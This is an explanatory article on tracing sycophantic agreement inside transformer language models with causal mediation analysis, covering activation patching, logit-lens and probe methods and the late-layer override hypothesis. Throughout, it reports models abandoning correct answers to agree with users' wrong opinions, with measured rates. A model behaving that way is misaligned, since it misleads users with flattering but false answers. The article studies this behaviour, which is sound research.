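# Causal mediation analysis of sycophantic agreement in transformer language models

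## What sycophantic agreement is and how a transformer produces an answer

Sycophantic agreement is a language model's tendency to give the wrong answer that a user says they believe, on a question it would otherwise answer correctly. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a four-choice science question. The model correctly picks (D), Helium, when given the question alone, but picks (B), Hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)" without giving a reason.

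The plain run is the model's computation on the question alone, and the opinion run is its computation on the same question with a wrong opinion added. Chen and colleagues call the opinion run the deceptive run, and other papers use "hinted" or "pressured" run. Studying what happens inside the model during these runs requires access to its internal numbers, so researchers use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the models studied have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

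### What counts as sycophantic agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, define the behaviour using the user's claim *c*, the model's answer *y* and the true answer *y\**. Agreement is sycophantic when *y* = *c* but *c* ≠ *y\**, and genuine when *y* = *c* = *y\**. Because a model may also repeat a wrong claim out of ignorance, they keep only questions that it answers correctly under a neutral prompt. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy causally, as a change of answer brought about by the user's stated belief, so agreement that would have occurred anyway does not count. A single transcript therefore cannot establish sycophantic agreement without the model's answer to a neutral prompt for comparison.

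Sycophantic agreement is distinct from praise. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model replies that the user is brilliant and the answer is 5, the reply contains both, but either can occur without the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two can also be changed largely independently inside the model. For each of three behaviours (sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise), they took the average difference in internal activations between examples with and without the behaviour, then added that difference to the activations while the model was running. In Qwen3-30B, adding the difference for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers. The larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged about one point.

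Reasonable updating is harder to distinguish from sycophancy. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of a patient who changes their mind on hearing a doctor's diagnosis, which is not sycophantic because the diagnosis is evidence. A user's bare opinion is also evidence, though weak. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore judge a change of answer by the evidence available when the model makes it, regardless of whether the new answer is correct. They treat sycophancy as giving the user's word more weight than it deserves.

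Their experiments suggest that this excess has less to do with pleasing the user than the name implies. Four frontier models followed wrong claims from apparently credible sources, such as experts and textbooks, far more often than wrong claims from the user. The user's wrong opinion also moved them by a similar amount whether the prompt said that the user or only an independent grader would see the reply. *BASIL* (2025) measures how much the model's stated probabilities change when a third party holds a belief, and then how much further they change when the belief is the user's own. Simply comparing the plain run with the opinion run measures both changes together.

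A model that reads "I believe the answer is (B)" might also output B partly because it is copying a letter that has just appeared. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this with a sentence that endorses nothing, "One of the listed options is B." In all 13 model versions they examined, this sentence moved the answer towards B between half as much and as much as a professor's statement did. Even a statement from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" moved the answer towards the option named, although such a person's choice is, if anything, a reason to avoid that option.

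Much of what studies record as deference is therefore a response to the option's letter, but the letter cannot explain all of it. Chen and colleagues also ran a version in which the user described the wrong option without using its letter or any of its content words, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" for hydrogen. The models agreed with the user more often when given these descriptions than when given the letter.

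### How often it happens

The behavioural work goes back to 2022, when Perez and colleagues generated test questions automatically in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They found that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer, according to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) extended the finding to plainly false statements. Nearly all the models tested rejected these statements close to 100% of the time when asked neutrally, but tended to endorse them once the user did.

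In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) moved from constructed tests to free-form conversation with five commercial and open assistants. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2, even though the user had added "but I'm really not sure". The assistants also gave biased feedback on users' work, backed down when asked "Are you sure?" and repeated users' mistakes. The models are now outdated, but researchers still use the experimental template.

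The most quoted recent figure comes from *When Truth Is Overridden* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025). They put a user's opinion, which always named a wrong option, before questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Seven models of similar size agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

This agreement rate overstates sycophantic agreement as defined above, because it includes questions that the model gets wrong unaided and because a model guessing at random would agree a quarter of the time. Several of the seven models, such as Pythia and OPT, are older base models, trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants.

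Rates are lower among questions the model can answer. Chen and colleagues found that 32.8% of such questions flipped in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This count is generous because a question qualified if any one of its three wrong options flipped the answer. Yao and colleagues chose one wrong option per question in advance and found rates of 12% to 52% across assistant-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

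Sycophantic agreement persists in newer and larger models, but its rate varies widely. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. In half of those items, the model had first answered wrongly and the user was right, so the figures measure how readily each model follows the user in general. Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from credible sources less often, at 27% compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

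### From prompt to answer

All of these models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector at a position; each computes something and adds the result. The running sum at a position is its residual stream. In the notation of Vennemeyer and colleagues, layer ℓ does the following:

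$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$$

$$h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'_\ell))$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, and LN is a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range. Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and MLP is the multilayer perceptron, a small network inside each layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all.

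The MLP layer works on one position's vector and has no access to the others. Attention heads do all the carrying between positions, and they carry in one direction only: a position can receive information from earlier tokens and from itself, never from later ones. Elhage and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, divide the work of a head into two parts. One part compares the current position *t* with every position *s* up to that point and gives each a weight $a_{t,s}$, with the weights summing to one. The other part, a matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what a position passes on if it receives weight. With $x_s$ for the rescaled residual stream at position *s*, the head adds this to position *t*:

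$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

An opinion can therefore change a head's output either by shifting the attention weights, so that the head draws on different tokens, or by changing the information in the tokens it already draws on.

The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt. Chen and colleagues end their prompts with the opening of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token has to be the letter. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In a multiple-choice test, only the scores of the four letters matter.

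This architecture restricts how the opinion can affect the answer. The opinion comes earlier in the prompt, and the model's answer depends on the last token. Since only attention heads move information between positions, every route from the opinion to the last token includes at least one head. The route may be direct, or it may run through other tokens, such as those of option (B), which could receive information about the user's endorsement and then pass it on. Word order matters for the indirect route. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, so every token of the question and its options can receive information from it. If they had put it afterwards, those tokens would hold exactly the same vectors in both runs.

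The usual measure of the opinion's effect is the logit difference, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the answer the user stated:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{stated}}$$

The correct answer's lead over the user's option is more informative than a count of flipped answers. Suppose the lead is 5 in the plain run and 1 in the opinion run. The opinion has removed most of the lead, but a count of flips would record no effect. Yao and colleagues call the amount removed (here 4) the push, and an answer can flip to the user's option only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. They found that the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between a model's loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead varied several-fold. A low flip rate may therefore mean that the user's opinion has little effect on the model, or only that the original leads are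 large.

### What the logit lens and probes can show

Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, one can take the stream at an intermediate layer and put it through the output step early, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This is the logit lens. For layer ℓ and the last token it gives

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{head}} \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_{\text{head}}$ is the unembedding matrix and Norm the model's final rescaling step. Applied layer by layer to a plain run and an opinion run, the lens shows at what depth the correct letter or the user's letter pulls ahead.

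*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also reports that a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths, in which case the output matrix is unsuitable for decoding its early layers. Chen and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the lens detects only what already has the form of an answer. A vector at the last token could mark "the option the user named" and determine the model's answer without yet encoding a letter, and the lens reading would not change.

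Probes partly fill that gap. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a given fact in a model's internal activations, whatever form the fact takes there. Chen and colleagues, for example, train a probe on the output of a single attention head to predict which of the four options the user endorsed. They test it on held-out questions and compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. If the real probe does clearly better, the head's output contains that information.

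A probe can find that information even if the model doesn't use it. At the tokens of the opinion sentence, a probe would recover the user's choice almost perfectly because the letter is in the input, even in a model whose answers didn't depend on the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that a representation can predict a behaviour without helping to produce it. The logit lens has the same weakness. It may show that the last token favours (B) from some layer onwards, but the information that caused this could have arrived many layers earlier. To find a cause, one has to change an activation and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another.

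In all of this work, depth means the layer number, but papers number layers differently. For Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues number the 32 layers from 0 to 31, whereas Wang and colleagues call the last one Layer 32. A one-layer difference between two papers may therefore come only from the numbering, but a difference of five or ten layers is a real disagreement about when the opinion takes effect. Some papers do differ by that much, and they disagree about which route the opinion sentence takes to reach the answer and at what depth.

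## How causal mediation analysis traces a stated opinion

Activation patching is an application of causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. The method comes from epidemiology. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, and those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. An epidemiologist may want to know how much of the drug's total effect came from the aspirin. Similarly, researchers studying sycophantic agreement want to know how much of the opinion sentence's effect on the answer passes through a particular attention head, or through the last token's residual stream at a particular layer.

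### From drug trials to language models

The question is hard to answer for patients. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that even a randomized crossover trial, in which every patient receives both the drug and the placebo at different times, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defined both effects in a way that also works for nonlinear systems. Compared with not giving the drug, the indirect effect for one patient is the change in outcome if they don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken on it. The direct effect is the change if they get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.

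Doctors generally cannot follow either instruction, because they can learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment only by treating the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Researchers avoid this problem with a language model because they can run the same model on a question with and without the stated opinion, and the first run does not affect the second. They can also set any activation to any value. This lets them compute Pearl's hypothetical quantities by recording the activation in one run, writing it into the other and letting the model finish.

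In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2, in what they describe as a first attempt to use mediation analysis on language models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. After "The man said that", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. The treatment was the change from "nurse" to "man", and the outcome was the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she". To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it had taken in the run with "man".

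In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which activations help a model recall a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model completes the sentence with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made that answer less likely, then restored one original activation at a time to see which brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right completion in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Studies of sycophantic agreement mostly follow this design, but use a wrong opinion instead of noise.

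### The effects and their formulas

The treatment is the opinion sentence, with *x* = 1 for a prompt that contains it (the opinion run) and *x* = 0 for one that does not (the plain run). The mediator is an activation the researcher chooses, and $M_0$ and $M_1$ are its values in the plain run and the opinion run. The outcome *Y*(*x*, *m*) is the logit difference when the model runs on prompt *x* with the activation set to *m*. So $Y(0, M_0)$ and $Y(1, M_1)$ are the logit differences in the plain and opinion runs with no intervention.

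The two mixed cases require a patch. A restoring patch copies the activation from the plain run into the opinion run and yields $Y(1, M_0)$. An inducing patch copies it from the opinion run into the plain run and yields $Y(0, M_1)$. These four numbers are enough to define four effects:

$$\text{total effect} = Y(1, M_1) - Y(0, M_0)$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y(1, M_0) - Y(0, M_0)$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y(0, M_1) - Y(0, M_0)$$

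$$\text{total indirect effect} = Y(1, M_1) - Y(1, M_0)$$

The total effect is the full change in the logit difference that the opinion causes. The natural direct effect is the change the opinion causes when the chosen activation is held at its plain-prompt value. Both indirect effects are the change caused by switching only that activation from its plain-prompt value to its opinion-prompt value. The natural indirect effect is measured while the model runs on the plain prompt, and the total indirect effect while it runs on the opinion prompt.

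The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect always add up to the total effect, because $Y(1, M_0)$ appears in both with opposite signs and cancels. Pearl showed that the natural direct and natural indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but they need not in a transformer, which is nonlinear.

Papers usually report the result of a restoring patch as a fraction. The version that Chen and colleagues use, the normalized logit difference, is

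$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the whole of the plain run's lead for the correct answer. Substituting the definitions shows which causal quantity this is:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{Y(1, M_0) - Y(1, M_1)}{Y(0, M_0) - Y(1, M_1)} = \frac{\text{total indirect effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

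The numerator is the total indirect effect and the denominator is the total effect, both with their signs reversed, so the minus signs cancel. The fraction becomes unstable when the opinion has hardly any effect, because the denominator is then close to zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this by patching only questions on which the opinion flips the answer. On those questions, the plain lead is positive and the opinion lead is negative, so the denominator cannot be zero. Their shares therefore describe cases in which the opinion changed the answer, and may not apply to questions on which it didn't.

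Terminology varies a good deal between papers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the restoring patch "denoising" and the inducing patch "noising". *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which studies persuasive passages placed before multiple-choice questions, calls the restoring patch "corruption" and the inducing patch "recovery". Vig and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both report an "indirect effect", but Vig and colleagues used inducing patches and Meng and colleagues used restoring ones.

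A restoring patch can test both sufficiency and necessity, so papers that describe it differently can also seem to contradict each other. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as a test of sufficiency, whereas Sun and colleagues use a patch in the same direction to test necessity. If the patch works, the activation from the plain run was sufficient to restore the correct answer, and the activation it replaced was necessary for the wrong one.

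### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a model answers a question correctly in the plain run, with a logit difference of +4. Adding the user's wrong opinion to the prompt lowers the logit difference to −2, so the model gives the user's answer. A researcher then patches the output of one attention head in both directions. The restoring patch raises the logit difference in the opinion run from −2 to −0.5, and the inducing patch lowers it in the plain run from +4 to +3.4.

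| Effect | Calculation | Value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −2 − 4 | −6 | 1.00 |
| Natural direct | −0.5 − 4 | −4.5 | 0.75 |
| Total indirect (restoring patch) | −2 − (−0.5) | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| Natural indirect (inducing patch) | 3.4 − 4 | −0.6 | 0.10 |

The effects are negative because the opinion reduces the correct answer's lead. The two measures of the head's effect differ, but both are correct. The change in the head's output reduces the lead by 0.6, a tenth of the opinion's total effect, when the rest of the model has processed no opinion, and by 1.5, a quarter of the total, when the rest of the model has processed one. This could happen if the head marked option (B) at the last token, and later heads responded fully to the mark only when the tokens of option (B) also carried some information about the user's endorsement.

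The choice of outcome measure also affects these shares. Meng et al. and Sun et al. measure changes in the probability of the correct answer, not in logits. If the two letters were the only possible answers, leads of +4, +3.4, −0.5 and −2 would correspond to probabilities of about 98%, 97%, 38% and 12%. On that scale, the restoring patch recovers 30% of the lost probability, while the inducing patch causes less than 2% of the loss. The softmax function flattens out near 100%, so the inducing patch barely changes the probability when the model is already confident. Shares from a paper that uses probabilities are therefore not comparable with shares from one that uses logit differences.

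### Interaction, and why shares need not sum to one

The gap between the two indirect effects is the interaction between the mediator and the rest of the model:

$$\text{interaction} = Y(1, M_1) - Y(1, M_0) - Y(0, M_1) + Y(0, M_0)$$

In the example, the interaction is −0.9, or 15% of the total effect. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* that choosing between the two ways of splitting a total effect amounts to assigning this interaction to either the direct or the indirect effect, and that the choice is often somewhat arbitrary. The head's contribution includes the interaction when measured with a restoring patch, but not with an inducing patch.

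Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out when the interaction is large in a transformer. They count the unaltered prompt as the treatment, so the effect they call "pure" is the one a restoring patch measures, but the interaction formula is the same either way. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the mediator's output between the two runs, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses the mediator. Then

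$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \, \bar H \, \delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ measures how curved the remaining computation is, averaged over the region between the runs. The interaction disappears if the mediator does not change, if nothing else changes, or if the rest of the computation simply adds the two changes together.

The two patches therefore give more similar results when the prompts are closely matched. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by each patch. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. When the prompts differed more, it was about 0.51, and in GPT-2 XL it fell to 0.10 on one task. None of these tasks involved a user's opinion, but an opinion adds a whole sentence to the prompt, so a list of the most important heads may well depend on the direction of the patch.

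The shares of individual heads can't be added up to get the portion of the opinion's effect that they explain together, even without any interaction between their effects. Suppose an early head passes the opinion to a later head, which writes it to the last token, and this route accounts for 40% of the total effect. Patching either head alone restores 40%, so the shares add up to 80% because the same route is counted twice.

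Interactions between heads can make the shares sum to more or less than one. Suppose two heads carry the opinion and the model adopts the user's answer only if both of them do. Restoring either head fully recovers the correct answer, so the restoring shares sum to two. Inducing either head alone has no effect, so the inducing shares sum to zero. If either head is enough to produce the user's answer, the heads are redundant. The inducing shares then sum to two and the restoring shares to zero, so a search that restores one head at a time would miss both.

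In real models, the effects of individual components sometimes add up approximately, but not always. When Vig and colleagues summed the separate effects of all attention heads, the total was within about 11% of the effect of changing all the heads together. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, whereas the joint effect was 112.3. In one case in the same model, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads at once lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than patching a subset of 26 did.

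Exact decompositions exist, but there are too many of them. With two mediators, where the earlier one can affect the later one, an effect can travel through neither, through only the first, through only the second, or through both in sequence. Daniel and colleagues show that there are 24 ways to write the total effect as a sum over these four routes, depending on the state in which the other routes are held when each one is measured. In a model with over a thousand heads, the practical way to measure the combined effect of a group of them is to patch the whole group in one run.

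### Prompts of unequal length

A patch needs a corresponding token position in both runs. Vig and colleagues swapped one word for another, and Meng and colleagues added noise to words already in the prompt, so their prompts kept the same number of tokens. Inserting an opinion sentence adds tokens, which shifts everything after it to later positions, and the opinion's own tokens have no counterpart in the run without the opinion.

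The simplest solution is to patch only the last token. Chen and colleagues' prompts end in the same words with or without the opinion, so the final position has the same role in both. This approach also works across turns of a conversation. In one of their tests, the model first answers correctly, the user disagrees and proposes another option, and the model answers again. They copied activations from the position just before the first answer to the position just before the second, even though the second prompt was one exchange longer.

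Other positions are harder to match between prompts. A researcher can match the tokens of the question and its options by their text instead of by their index in the sequence. The opinion's own tokens can be matched only if the plain prompt has filler in the same place. Sun and colleagues replace the persuasive passage with a neutral sentence. For part of their analysis, they keep the passage and anonymize only its keywords, such as the name of the wrong answer, so that any difference in activations must come from those words.

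Filler also changes the treatment. Comparing an opinion with nothing measures the effect of adding text as well as the effect of what the text says. Comparing it with a neutral sentence mostly removes the effect of adding text. The extra length alone may matter little. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions that it answered correctly with high confidence. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, the model's answer flipped on 44.0% of them. Padding the user's message to the length of three other models' arguments raised this only to 45.5%.

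### Patching the residual stream layer by layer

The coarsest patch replaces the last token's entire residual stream vector at one layer. A researcher stores this vector for every layer of the plain run, then repeats the opinion run once per layer. In each repeat, the researcher overwrites the vector at one layer with the stored vector from the same layer, and the later layers compute as usual. The researcher then plots the normalized logit difference against the layer.

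Both ends of the curve are fixed in advance. Before the first layer, the last token's vector encodes only the token itself. That token is the same in both prompts, so the patch changes nothing and the recovery is zero. After the final layer *L*, the model computes its logits from the last token's vector $h_T^{(L)}$ and nothing else. Once the patch has replaced that vector with the one from the plain run, the logits must be those of the plain run:

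$$\Delta_{\text{patched}}(L) = \Delta_{\text{plain}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar\Delta(L) = 1$$

Full recovery at the final layer occurs for any model, opinion or mechanism, so it is not evidence that the late layers cause sycophantic agreement. Meng and colleagues likewise called a strong effect at the last token in the last layers "unsurprising" in their work on factual recall. The informative part of the recovery curve is the depth at which it begins to rise.

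Kumarappan and Mujoo illustrate the difference. They added three other language models' arguments for a wrong answer to the prompt and patched the hidden state at each layer. A patch at any layer from 18 upwards restored 96% of the lost probability of the correct answer. High recovery was inevitable near layer 32, but recovery this high at layer 18 means that nearly all of the damage had reached the last token by then.

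A low value in the early part of the curve is harder to interpret, because the patch leaves the rest of the prompt untouched. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the attention output at the last token in the layer after the patch is

$$a_T^{(\ell+1)} = \mathrm{attn}^{(\ell+1)}\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_{T-1}^{(\ell)},\ h_{T,\text{plain}}^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The patch replaces only the last token's vector with the one from the plain run. The vectors at the opinion sentence's tokens are unchanged, as are those at any option tokens that have taken up information from it. Heads in later layers can read from all of these and copy the opinion to the last token again. If the opinion reaches the last token at layer 8 and again at layer 15, a patch at layer 10 removes the first copy, but the second makes up for it and the curve stays near zero.

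Some effect of the opinion has therefore reached the last token by the layer where the rise starts, and it may have arrived earlier. This effect may not be a record of the user's choice. By a given layer, the last token in the plain run may already carry information about the correct answer, and the patch transfers this too. Chen and colleagues address that possibility with a control run in which they swap the letters of two options and state no opinion.

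An inducing patch at the last token avoids the problem of repeated delivery, because the prompt that receives the patch contains no opinion sentence for later heads to copy from. Any shift towards the user's answer therefore comes from what the last token had accumulated by the patched layer. Later heads can still attend to the question and its options, though, and may rebuild the correct answer from them. If the patch produces no shift, the opinion may not have reached the last token by that layer, or later layers may have overridden it.

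### Single heads and their attention patterns

To find out which components brought the opinion to the last token, researchers patch the output of one attention head at a time. The head adds a vector $o_t$ to the residual stream at the last token, and the patch replaces this vector with the one the same head produced in the plain run. The patch leaves the contributions of earlier layers unchanged, and later layers respond to the change. Patching every head in Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 runs per question. The same procedure works for the output of an MLP layer.

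Patching head outputs only at the last token can detect only the final step in the path from the user's opinion to the model's answer. A head that transfers the user's endorsement from the opinion sentence to the tokens of option (B) writes this information at those tokens, so replacing its output at the last token has no effect, however important the head is. Sun and colleagues therefore also patch attention outputs at the tokens of the answer options.

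Even a large effect does not reveal whether the opinion altered the head's attention weights $a_{t,s}$, the contents $x_s$ of the tokens it draws on, or both. Patching the attention pattern alone separates these possibilities. The head receives its weights from the plain run but applies them to the token contents of the opinion run:

$$\tilde o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a^{\text{plain}}_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x^{\text{opinion}}_s$$

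If replacing only a head's attention pattern brings back the correct answer, the opinion had acted mainly by redirecting the head's attention. Vig and colleagues used attention weights as mediators in 2020. Sun and colleagues tested head 24 in layer 17 of a Llama-3 model on questions where a persuasive passage had changed the answer. Replacing the head's whole output raised the probability of the correct option by an average of 47.28 percentage points. Replacing only its attention pattern raised it by 42.10 points, or 89% as much.

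The model multiplies weights by token contents, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, as with two interacting heads. The remaining 11% therefore does not measure the contribution of the changed token contents alone.

### Path patching

Patching a head's output alters everything that depends on it, including later heads, MLP layers and the final logits. Path patching changes what just one of these receives. Suppose head A in an early layer has a large effect, and the hypothesis is that A works by influencing head B in a later layer. Write B's output as *b*(*A*, *r*), where *r* stands for the rest of the model, and the logit difference as *y*(*A*, *B*, *r*). An ordinary restoring patch on A gives

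$$y\big(A_0,\ b(A_0, r_1),\ r_1\big)$$

since B recomputes its output from the patched A. A restoring patch on the path from A to B gives

$$y\big(A_1,\ b(A_0, r_1),\ r_1\big)$$

Path patching takes two steps. First, the researcher calculates what B would output in the opinion run if only A had behaved as in the plain run. Then they repeat the opinion run with A unchanged and B set to that value. If the path patch restores as much as the ordinary patch on A, A's influence runs through B. If it restores little, A must work mainly through other components. For simplicity, *r* is fixed here, but in a real model the researcher also has to decide whether components between A and B may react to the change in A.

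Tracing an effect along a chosen path relies on Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect, in which every connection outside that path keeps its reference value. Pearl noted that some of these effects can't be estimated in human studies, even without hidden common causes. In a network, researchers can measure them with only a few more runs, but there are many candidate paths to test. Llama-3.1-8B has about half a million pairs of heads in different layers, so researchers normally use ordinary patching to narrow the list first.

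Heimersheim and Nanda use a circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace" to show what the finer resolution adds. The vector for "Peace" could matter as input to an attention head, to a neuron in the next layer, or to both. Patching the word's vector everywhere cannot distinguish these cases, but patching separate connections shows that restoring "Nobel" as input to the head and "Peace" as input to the neuron is enough.

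A related technique blocks a path instead of isolating it. Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state while freezing later MLP layers at their damaged values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which implied that those states had been working through the MLP layers. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern. Sun and colleagues patched early layers while holding fixed the attention patterns of the later, answer-selecting heads, which suppressed the answer changes that the early patch otherwise produced. When they instead copied only the attention patterns produced by the early patch into a fresh run, they reproduced much of the patch's effect. Together, the two tests are strong evidence for a connection, because either one alone could not rule out a second route of similar importance.

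### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Unlike patching, it needs no second prompt, and it is closer to what a developer might do to make a model less sycophantic. As Chen and colleagues explain, the plain run and the opinion run differ only in the opinion, so patching a head replaces only the part of its output that varies with the opinion, whereas setting its output to zero removes all of it. If a head writes the same vector in both runs, patching it has no effect, but ablating it may ruin the model's answers.

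In Pearl's terms, comparing the two runs with the head set to zero gives a controlled direct effect, *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0). This is the effect the opinion still has when the mediator is fixed at a value the researcher chose rather than one it would have taken naturally. To extend the invented example, suppose that ablating the head changes the opinion run from −2 to +1 and the plain run from +4 to +3. The model now answers correctly despite the opinion, whose effect has shrunk from −6 to −2. But the correct answer's lead in the plain run has also fallen by a quarter, which suggests that the head helped to answer the question as well as to carry the opinion. Chen and colleagues therefore report accuracy without the opinion next to every ablation result.

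The head may also never output zero in normal use, so later layers may respond to it atypically. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for patching reward models, recommends zero ablation only when no pair of contrasting prompts is available. Studies of sycophantic agreement always have such a pair, so they use ablation mainly to test whether heads already found by patching can be removed without unacceptable side effects.

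## The view that late layers override the correct answer

Wang and colleagues argue that when a model agrees sycophantically, it processes the question normally through most of its layers, and the user's opinion begins to dominate only in the later ones. In a paper first posted in August 2025 and published at the AAAI conference in 2026, they conclude that sycophancy comes from "a structural override of learned knowledge in deeper layers".

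The evidence that late layers override the correct answer looks strong. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the logit lens gave similar readings for the plain run and the opinion run until past the middle of the network. The user's answer then overtook the correct one in the opinion run, and swapping late activations between the runs changed the models' answers in both directions. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found similar evidence on a related problem, testing models on prompts that contained wrongly answered examples. In GPT-J, switching off only the attention heads in the late layers recovered almost as much accuracy as stopping the computation early. If late heads can override a correct answer computed in earlier layers, a user's stated opinion might also take effect there.

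 If late heads can spoil an answer that earlier layers have worked out, a stated opinion might do its damage in the same place.

### The Decision Score

Wang and colleagues apply the logit lens at the answer position after every layer, which gives a score for each of the four letters. They then rescale the scores so that layers can be compared:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}} + \epsilon}$$

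Here $l_x$ is the lens score of letter *x*, $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The highest-scoring letter gets a Decision Score of 1 and the lowest-scoring letter gets 0. If A to D have lens scores of 2, 5, 3 and 1, their Decision Scores are 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0.

In layers 1 to 10 of Llama, the correct answer and the user's answer have similar Decision Scores in both runs. The curves separate at around layers 16 to 19, as the plain run moves towards the correct answer and the opinion run towards the user's. Wang and colleagues put the turning point at about layer 19 of 32 in Llama and at layer 22 of 28 in Qwen.

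These curves fit the word "override" less well than the paper's title suggests. An override implies that the model first favoured the correct answer and then dropped it, but Wang and colleagues report that the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer" when the opinion is present. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes a real reversal in Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, on classification tasks where the examples in the prompt carried misleading labels. At layers 9 to 11, the lens gave the correct answer nearly 100% of the time with or without the misleading labels. The model lost it only in layers 12 to 15.

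Averaging could hide such reversals in Wang and colleagues' data, because their curves pool questions on which the model gives in with questions on which it does not. When the user also described their expertise, Llama answered correctly on 42% to 43% of questions and gave the user's answer on 46% to 49%. The average of two groups like these would show only a moderate preference for either answer, even if the model had a strong preference on every question.

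### The later divergence

The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. *P* is the lens's distribution over possible next tokens in the plain run, and *Q* is the distribution at the same layer of the opinion run:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The result is zero when the distributions are identical. In Llama it stays negligible through the early and middle layers, then rises sharply after the Decision Scores have separated. Wang and colleagues infer from this delay that the output preference shifts first, and that a deeper change in the model's internal representations then consolidates it.

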